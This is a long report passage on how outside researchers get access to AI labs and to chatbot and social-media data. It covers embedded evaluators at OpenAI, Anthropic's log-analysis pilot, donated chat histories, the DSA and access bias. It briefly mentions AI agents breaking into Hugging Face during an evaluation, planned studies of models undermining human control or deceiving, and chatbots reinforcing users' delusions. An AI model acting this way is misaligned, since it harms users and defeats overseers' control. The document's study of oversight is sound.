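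The US has no comparable federal law. Government reviews of advanced models are voluntary, and officials told companies they would not publish the framework for these reviews, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that the public can see and question the work, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

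California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated when they broke in. The outside investigation happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

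Developers can also refuse government testing where the law does not require it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

That same month, the leading developers said they would let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access that employees have.

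More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their access and have no other significant business with the developer. They also wanted each developer to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagreed.

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve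 whole reports, but that it would remove secret details and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
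| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. It will also be able to query saved versions of the model, which it could not do in the Hugging Face investigation.

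OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is better than a silent omission. Readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

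NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics also doubt that conflict-of-interest rules can make embedded evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company during the work and fears losing both the job and his next invitation if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's existing standard doesn't cover pending job offers and can't remove the hope of future access. A rule could temporarily ban evaluators from taking such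 jobs, but the problem of future access would remain as long as the developer decides whom to invite.

Independent testers can work without the developer's invitation, study questions it dislikes and publish the results without its approval, but they usually can't see unreleased models, training records or internal logs. That may not matter much for a fairness audit. Finding out whether training rewarded deception requires access to the training records, so at present the auditor has to be an embedded evaluator or a regulator. Once the model is public, independent testers can check some of the embedded evaluators' conclusions against its behaviour, provided the developer doesn't close their accounts.

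## Conversation logs of AI chatbots

Testing a chatbot, even with access to the model's parameters, can show what it is able to say but not what people ask it, how long they keep talking or what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot sometimes agrees with a user who believes that strangers are spying on him. To judge how much this matters, she needs the company's logs, which show how many users express such beliefs and how the chatbot replies to them over weeks of conversation. The logs can't prove that the chatbot made anyone worse, because people with delusions may talk to it more. Researchers need an experiment to establish that, as they do with social media feeds.

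### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. OpenAI's economic research team and Harvard economist David Deming wrote the paper. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says 1.5 million conversations.

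Researchers studied ChatGPT messages without reading them, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Software removed personal information, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. The researchers worked in a secure environment where they could run only pre-approved queries and see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

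Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. OpenAI classed 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40% as "doing" a task and 11% as "expressing". The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported that 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings and personal reflections. OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small", but if it also applied to 2.5 billion daily messages, it would amount to about 48 million a day.

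OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers July 2024 to September 2026, and anyone can download and reuse the figures. For an earlier edition, OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations at random from each month, according to its *Download data and methodology*. It left out users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of letting their messages be used to train models, deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or no longer active. These exclusions protect privacy, but they make the data nearly useless for studying harm to teenagers, and they probably remove much of the worst misuse.

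Outside researchers can redraw OpenAI's charts and try its published classification prompts on other conversations, but they cannot reclassify the original messages or split a category into smaller ones. For example, "practical guidance", one of the largest categories, can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

OpenAI has also studied how ChatGPT affects users, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days with different settings, such as text or voice. The effect of voice conversations depended on people's emotional state at the start of the trial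 and on how long they used the chatbot.

A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average across all messages, like the 1.9% above, is a poor measure of how heavily those few people rely on ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's Clio and Economic Index

Anthropic analyses conversations with its model Claude using a tool it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Staff see the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

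The company uses the tool for its Economic Index, a series of reports by its own researchers. The first edition took about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The March 2026 edition also used a million conversations, from one week in February. In that sample, people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026). The difference remained after adjusting for the type of task, but people who get poor results may be more likely to stop using Claude, which would produce the same pattern.

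Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced weekly samples of conversations with continuous ones. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic also linked the logs to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were not representative of workers in general, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

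Outsiders can download data behind the index, but again only as totals. The companies also decide which categories to report. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports on chatbot use did not mention erotic conversations, though journalists and researchers have documented many. The companies may have counted them under a broader heading.

### Outside researchers' questions, Anthropic's logs

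Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups choose research questions about Claude's use. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and the non-profit METR. Each got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. METR's results came from conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

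The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work to themselves. The Oxford team's early results show that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. The results don't show which came first, because a friendly user may also draw friendlier replies.

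The researchers never saw the Claude conversations, so they could not check how Claude had classified them. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one question's results from Oxford's data because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

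Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without offering "nothing" as an option, Claude will find a fault in every one. A researcher could then report widespread harm in a sample of mostly ordinary conversations.

Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. It had no other say over the findings. It altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of each group's conversations, and gave reasons. Most of these clusters described how users had got around its safeguards.

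These terms gave the groups more independence than a company report allows. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, and its staff had the final say on which data to share. The design also works much better for studying common behaviour than rare harm. If a dangerous kind of conversation occurs once in 100,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three, and the tool will probably drop that cluster because it is too small. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially to improve privacy, which will hide more rare events. Each study also used a separate random sample, so nobody could follow the same users over months.

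Anthropic hasn't yet decided whether it can expand the programme. It has invited other researchers to say what they would study.

### Public collections and donated conversations

Researchers who want to read whole conversations have to find them elsewhere. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built WildChat by offering free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models to users of the website Hugging Face who agreed to share their conversations. WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain roughly a million conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's study, notes that both collections lean towards technical users because people had to seek out an unusual interface.

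Donated logs come from people using the ordinary product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 users, who had obtained them under the GDPR's right of access, which Uber drivers had also used. The conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets. Logs of short exchanges with a free demonstration may therefore reveal little about long relationships with a chatbot.

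Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories, then used software to find topics without relying on those categories. The software found uses that OpenAI's categories are too broad to show, such as translation between Urdu and English, the largest topic in Pakistan.

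By early 2026, about a fifth of the conversations in each country were mainly "expressing", compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's study. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies covered different countries and dates, and one counted conversations while the other counted messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also defined expressing more narrowly, as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, which should have lowered their figure.

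The rise over time is firmer evidence. Among 449 people with long histories, the share of expressing conversations grew by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. New kinds of users joining cannot explain the change, because both periods cover the same people.

One of the researchers also read 400 of the expressing conversations. Nearly all contained a request as well as a disclosure, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about a new medicine. Software that gives each message a single topic could label such a message as health and miss the distress, so OpenAI's figure of 1.9% may understate how often people confide in ChatGPT.

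The donors did paid online tasks, two-thirds were men, and many were students, so they do not represent their countries. Donors who choose which conversations to share add further bias. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts from users of the AI companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

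### How a skewed sample changes the estimate of a rare harm

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are heavy users, and that 1% of them develop a serious problem, such as a delusion that the chatbot reinforces. Among everyone else, the rate is 0.05%. With these invented figures, the rate for all users is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% = 0.0975%

or about one in 1,000. The table shows what a researcher would find in three large samples.

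| Sample | Share of heavy users | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 5% | 0.0975% |
| A collection that attracts heavy users | 50% | 0.525% |
| The same collection, if affected people are a fifth as likely to take part | About 50% | 0.105% |

Oversampling heavy users makes the harm look more than five times as common as it is. A researcher could correct for this by giving heavy users less weight if she knew that they make up 5% of all users, a figure the company could publish. To correct for the reluctance of affected people, she would need to know how reluctant they are. The last estimate is almost right, but only because two large errors happen to cancel out.

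Small samples can also miss rare effects. Even if 1,252 donors represented all users perfectly, the researcher would expect to find only one affected person among them and would have a 29% chance of finding none. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that a billion people now use ChatGPT. At the same rate, almost a million of them would be affected.

Researchers can instead ask people who say a chatbot harmed them to provide their logs, as they did for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). These logs show how such conversations develop but not how common they are, because the sample contains no unaffected users. The paper proposes that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories.

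### The privacy case against release

Companies have stronger grounds for withholding conversations than public posts. People write posts for others to read, but they may tell a chatbot about an illness, a debt or an affair that they have mentioned to nobody else. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that WildChat's users, who had agreed to share their conversations, had revealed identifiable details about themselves and about other people who had not given consent.

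As with Facebook's data, removing names from chatbot logs is not enough to protect users' privacy. A language model can also be used to guess traits that the writer never stated, a risk that *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people's views on sharing chatbot data depended mainly on conditions such as consent and anonymity.

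Publishing only totals reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, 70% of which show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company hides the "high" category for being too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy, which Facebook used for its web links, adds noise to limit what such subtraction can reveal. OpenAI does the same with its Signals figures. *SHIP* (2026) applies the method to summaries that a language model writes about many conversations. It cites a paper on Cliopatra, an attack that extracts private information from such summaries.

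Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London test its pilot data. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and could not identify any user. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, but not to a person. This is good evidence that the published totals are safe, but it doesn't show whether anyone could safely release the conversations themselves.

All these methods protect people by hiding small groups, which also hides people who suffer a rare harm. To study rare harms, it would make more sense to let a few vetted researchers read selected conversations in a secure environment, ideally with the users' consent. This would limit whose conversations are exposed and who sees them, but no major developer is known to offer such access.

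### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The extra duties apply four months after notification. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives it as "by January 2027".

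OpenAI will then have the same extra duties as other very large services, including keeping an archive of the adverts it has begun to introduce in ChatGPT across Europe.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect researchers to ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Vetted researchers could request internal records on this under Article 40(4). A study of elections might compare how often ChatGPT cites different newspapers with how often users click through to them.

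Article 40(12) will probably be less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social media, because it covers only publicly accessible data and most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions from many test accounts and record the sources it cites, but nobody has yet established whether these answers count as publicly accessible data.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. On that reading, the law would cover a conversation in which ChatGPT searches for election news at a user's request, but might not cover one in which someone describes a delusion for three hours and ChatGPT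 never searches.

They see a way to argue for wider coverage. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. This is plausible because the same model writes both kinds of answer and a single conversation can move between them. But OpenAI could contest it, and a regulator deciding on a request for chat logs would also have to weigh the privacy of people who never thought they were using a search engine.

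## How access decides which questions are studied

Researchers who can't read a company's chatbot logs use public collections instead. Research on social media has also relied on whatever data was available, on a much larger scale. Several reviews have counted those papers by platform.

### Research by platform

*A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024* covers 59 journals in fields such as communication, political science and psychology. About 51% of the studies that analysed social media data used Twitter and 17% used YouTube, although far more Americans use YouTube (84%) than Twitter (roughly 21%). About 83% of the studies used a single platform, so few could check whether a result from Twitter held on other platforms.

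Two other reviews used different methods. *Facebook Is “For Old People”* (2025) searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic articles, for the names of platforms. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) examined research on cities.

| Review | What it counted | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A systematic review* | Studies using social media data, 2010 to 2024 | 51% | 36% |
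| *Facebook Is “For Old People”* | Articles naming a platform in the title, abstract or keywords, up to 2022 | 30% | 36% |
| Smith and colleagues | 1,409 papers on cities that used social media data | 36% | 6% |

Twitter ranked second by number of academic articles in the Web of Science but 17th by number of monthly users. In *Under the Twitter streetlight*, an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch with data up to 2020, Kayser-Bril found about 2,300 academic articles with "Twitter" in the title and 53 with "Snapchat", which had twice as many daily users as Twitter. He calls this a "streetlight effect", the habit of searching only where it is easiest to look.

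Researchers interviewed for *To scrape or not to scrape, this is dilemma* said Twitter was popular with researchers because its data were so easy to get. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) had already attributed Twitter's dominance in research to its convenient API rather than to the platform's popularity or the quality of its data.

The number of users is a crude guide to how much research a platform deserves. Messenger had the fourth-most users but appeared in only 930 articles in the Web of Science, largely because its chats are private. Twitter attracted politicians and journalists, so political scientists had good reason to study it even if few voters used it.

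### After free access ended

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) found 33,306 studies published between 2006 and 2024 that used Twitter data. According to a summary of the paper, the number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022 and by 0.6% in 2023, when free academic access ended, then fell by 13% in 2024.

If output had kept growing by 25% a year, it would have reached 1.56 times its 2022 level by 2024 (1.25²). It was actually about 0.88 times its 2022 level (1.006 × 0.87), which is 44% below that projection. This probably exaggerates the loss, because the median growth rate includes Twitter's early years, when research grew quickly from almost nothing. But Murtfeldt and colleagues expect a further fall, since many of the 2024 papers probably used data collected before the API closed.

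In urban research, though, Smith and colleagues found that the use of Twitter data was already declining before the new prices arrived in 2023, with a marked drop from 2022. The prices can't have caused the drop in 2022, especially since papers take months or years to appear. Smith and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but suggest that researchers may also have lost interest in the platform. The end of the pandemic could have contributed too, because COVID-19 was the most common topic in the review of 59 journals.

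Surveys of researchers provide more direct evidence. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of Twitter-based projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. The figure combines different outcomes, since a team that moves to Reddit may still answer its question.

Many of the researchers leaving Twitter planned to move to platforms that offered some kind of API, according to an interview in Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter*. TikTok interested them, but many hesitated because they would have to submit their projects for approval. This is better evidence that access affects what gets studied than a falling number of papers, because these researchers were considering terms of access as they chose a new platform.

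### Methods that suit old data

Losing access also affects methods. Most research on detecting bots (accounts run by software) used Twitter data. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), researchers can't reliably check how well their detectors work without up-to-date data from X. A detector that worked well on bots in 2019 may miss those in 2026.

Academic work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or posts, has depended on old public datasets for much longer. One of the best known is MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from a website run by the University of Minnesota. Researchers use it for *offline tests*, which need no live users. They hide some of the films each person rated, let an algorithm make recommendations from the rest and count how many hidden films it recommends. A common score is

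recall at 10 = hidden films among the top ten recommendations / all hidden films

Suppose a researcher hides ten films that Maria watched. Algorithm A recommends ten famous films, including four of the hidden ones, and scores 0.4. Algorithm B recommends ten obscure films, including one of the hidden ones, and scores 0.1. The test counts the other nine films on B's list as mistakes, but Maria may never have heard of them. If she would have loved six of them, B is more useful. The researcher could find that out only by showing her both lists.

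An offline test can also favour an algorithm that imitates the system people were using when they produced the data. Maria could hardly watch a film that the old system had buried. If the company recorded how likely the old system was to show each item, a researcher can correct for this. When each user sees one item, the estimate is

expected result under the new system = average of (observed outcome × new probability / old probability)

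For example, if the old system showed a documentary to 10% of users at random and the new one would show it to 50%, each response to the documentary counts five times. Large weights make the estimate less certain, and the method fails for items that the old system never showed. It can't be used with MovieLens ratings because they don't record which films the website displayed or how likely it was to display them, although a company can log both.

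Film ratings also contain no information about political hostility or well-being. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the same new ranking methods reduced the time people spent on Facebook but increased it on X. Researchers could not have learned this from an offline score. Offline tests are an easy way to discard bad algorithms, but they encourage academics to study how well software predicts people's choices rather than how it affects people.

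### Ties between researchers and companies

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their funding or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

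| Type of tie | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie that readers could find in the article | 20% |
| Any tie the researchers found | 49% |

Readers could see a tie in only about two-fifths of the articles that had one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

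The definition of a tie is so broad that someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee would have one in an article about Twitter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend this by arguing that findings about social media can affect all the companies. Such a tie doesn't show that a company influenced the article. But the team probably missed many ties, because it relied on public records and left out the owners of TikTok and Snapchat. When it checked the CVs of journal editors, it found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company funded them.

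Most of the 1,210 authors had no known tie to a company. The 10% with the most company support accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. The same people often judge other researchers' work. Of the articles handled by academic editors, 35% had an editor with a recent tie, and none disclosed it.

When they include peer reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie in their writing or evaluation. This figure is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

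The team also sorted the articles into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tests whether volunteers would share false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. This fits the worry that companies prefer research on users' mistakes to research on their own products. But ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health and political behaviour, two subjects that have caused the companies a lot of trouble.

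Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether ties to companies change what researchers study or whether companies support people who already study convenient topics. They compared the studies' topics but not their findings, though they note that in other industries, studies with company links have consistently leaned towards the results the industry preferred. They also cite earlier research that suggests extensive industry influence in computer science, where most AI research is done, but their own figures cover only social media.

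Articles with ties to the companies had about twice the impact of the others, measured by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. The companies' publicity may have helped, but so may better data, because a platform-wide experiment deserves attention if nobody outside the company could have run it.

### Studies that researchers did not start

An abandoned study usually leaves no public record, so surveys are the main source of evidence. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) received 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of the 27 respondents who had used a company's existing programme for researchers, two got all the data they had asked for, 16 got some and nine got none. The regulator published no figure for how many of them then changed or dropped their projects.

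When the regulator asked what might prevent respondents from applying under Article 40(4), and let them choose several barriers, 58% named funding, 47% the application process, and 43% concerns about legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying these companies. The survey recorded worries about future applications and did not count lost studies. It circulated through research networks, so the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject.

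In the survey, 103 people expected to file a total of 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them within six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, the coordinators had received 49 applications from all researchers. Optimism must explain some of the gap, because people answered before the EU had settled the detailed rules, and only 16% had full funding. The difficulty of applying may explain some of the rest.

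For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about the companies' own data programmes and received 180 responses. They asked people who had not applied to a programme why they hadn't. The table gives the number of responses for some of the services.

| Service | Found the application problematic | Didn't know they could apply | Not interested in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
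| X | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta Content Library | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| TikTok | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| YouTube | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Google Search | 1 | 22 | 19 |
| Snapchat | 1 | 16 | 23 |
| Booking.com | 0 | 17 | 26 |

Although the numbers are small, they show that researchers wanted X's data but disliked the application process. Hardly anyone complained about applying to Snapchat or Booking.com, because most weren't interested in those companies' data or didn't know about their programmes. A simpler form might therefore lead to more studies of X, but would do little to increase research on Booking.com.

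Lack of interest may itself result from poor access. A doctoral student looking for a topic will find thousands of papers on Twitter to build on, along with shared software and a supervisor who knows the data, but much less on Snapchat.

Researchers sometimes change their plans for ethical reasons rather than because of a company. Kayser-Bril describes how Inês Narciso, a researcher in Lisbon, planned to join large WhatsApp groups to study disinformation. She gave up the idea after colleagues raised ethical concerns, and used data donated by individual users instead.

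### How true findings can mislead

Wagner's phrase "independence by permission" describes academics who work freely once a company has given them access. If the company chooses which studies to allow, the published research can mislead readers even when every finding is correct.

Suppose researchers propose 100 studies of a platform, and half of them would find that it causes harm. The company permits 20% of those and 80% of the rest.

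| | Would find harm | Would find no harm | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Permitted and published | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Refused | 40 | 10 | 80% |

When companies' control over access decides which questions are studied, the published findings are biased in the same way as a researcher's count of harmful posts after the platform has removed them. Repeating the published studies would not reveal this bias, because each would give the same result again. Running ten times as many studies on the same access terms would not help either.

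A company can produce the same effect without predicting results, by favouring certain topics. Suppose 50 of the proposals concern users' behaviour, and ten of these would find harm. The other 50 concern the platform's design, and 40 of these would find harm. The company knows only the topics, and permits 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. We can then expect eight of the 40 permitted studies of behaviour to find harm, and eight of the ten permitted studies of design. That makes 16 of the 50 published studies, or 32%, compared with 50% of the proposals.

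A careful reader can correct this second distortion by giving the two topics equal weight. Among the published studies, as among the proposals, 20% of those on behaviour and 80% of those on design find harm, so equal weighting brings the average back to 50%. If the company permitted no studies of design, the reader could not make this correction, because there would be no design results to weight.

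### Whether access is the cause

These percentages are invented, and companies rarely publish the proposals they refuse. Some research that companies approved has also embarrassed them. Meta's academic partners reported that misinformation sources had overwhelmingly conservative audiences, and that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook. Meta therefore did not block every unwelcome finding, but it could still have treated proposals unequally, since the first example also produces ten unwelcome findings.

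Researchers also choose topics for reasons unrelated to access. They need grants, they use the methods they learned as students, and they follow the news. Respondents to Coimisiún na Meán's survey were planning research under a law that gives them the same right to request data from every very large service, but they were most interested in TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Elections, civic debate and public security were the main focus for 42% of respondents, and people's physical or mental well-being for 3%. Years of unequal access may still have influenced these choices by shaping what researchers knew how to study.

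The evidence that access matters is strongest for the choice of platform. Researchers said they used Twitter because its data were easy to get, and many who lost those data looked for another platform with an API. The evidence that companies steer research away from harm is much weaker. It is mainly a correlation, in 295 articles, between ties to companies and research topics, and a tie to a company is not the same as access to its data.

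Counting new projects instead of published papers would better test how an API closure affects research. Funders and ethics boards record when projects start, so researchers could compare the number of new projects before and after a closure, both on that platform and on others whose terms stayed the same. If the number fell only on the affected platform, and soon after the closure, that would suggest lost access was the cause. A decline on all the platforms, or one that began a year before the closure, would suggest a change in research fashions or funding.

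Researchers could test whether company ties change what academics study by tracking the same academics from before their first company grant or dataset. If they moved from studying platform design to studying users' mistakes only afterwards, the tie may have changed their interests, but if they had always studied users' mistakes, the company probably chose them for it. A lottery would give stronger evidence. When a data programme has more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them at random, and researchers could later compare what the accepted and rejected applicants published.

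Neither method would reveal whether a company refuses the studies most likely to find harm. To find that out, researchers need a public register of every proposal, including the refused ones, with its question and the date of the decision. Independent experts who didn't know which proposals were refused could then judge which ones threatened the company most. The summaries that coordinators publish under the DSA leave out rejected applications.
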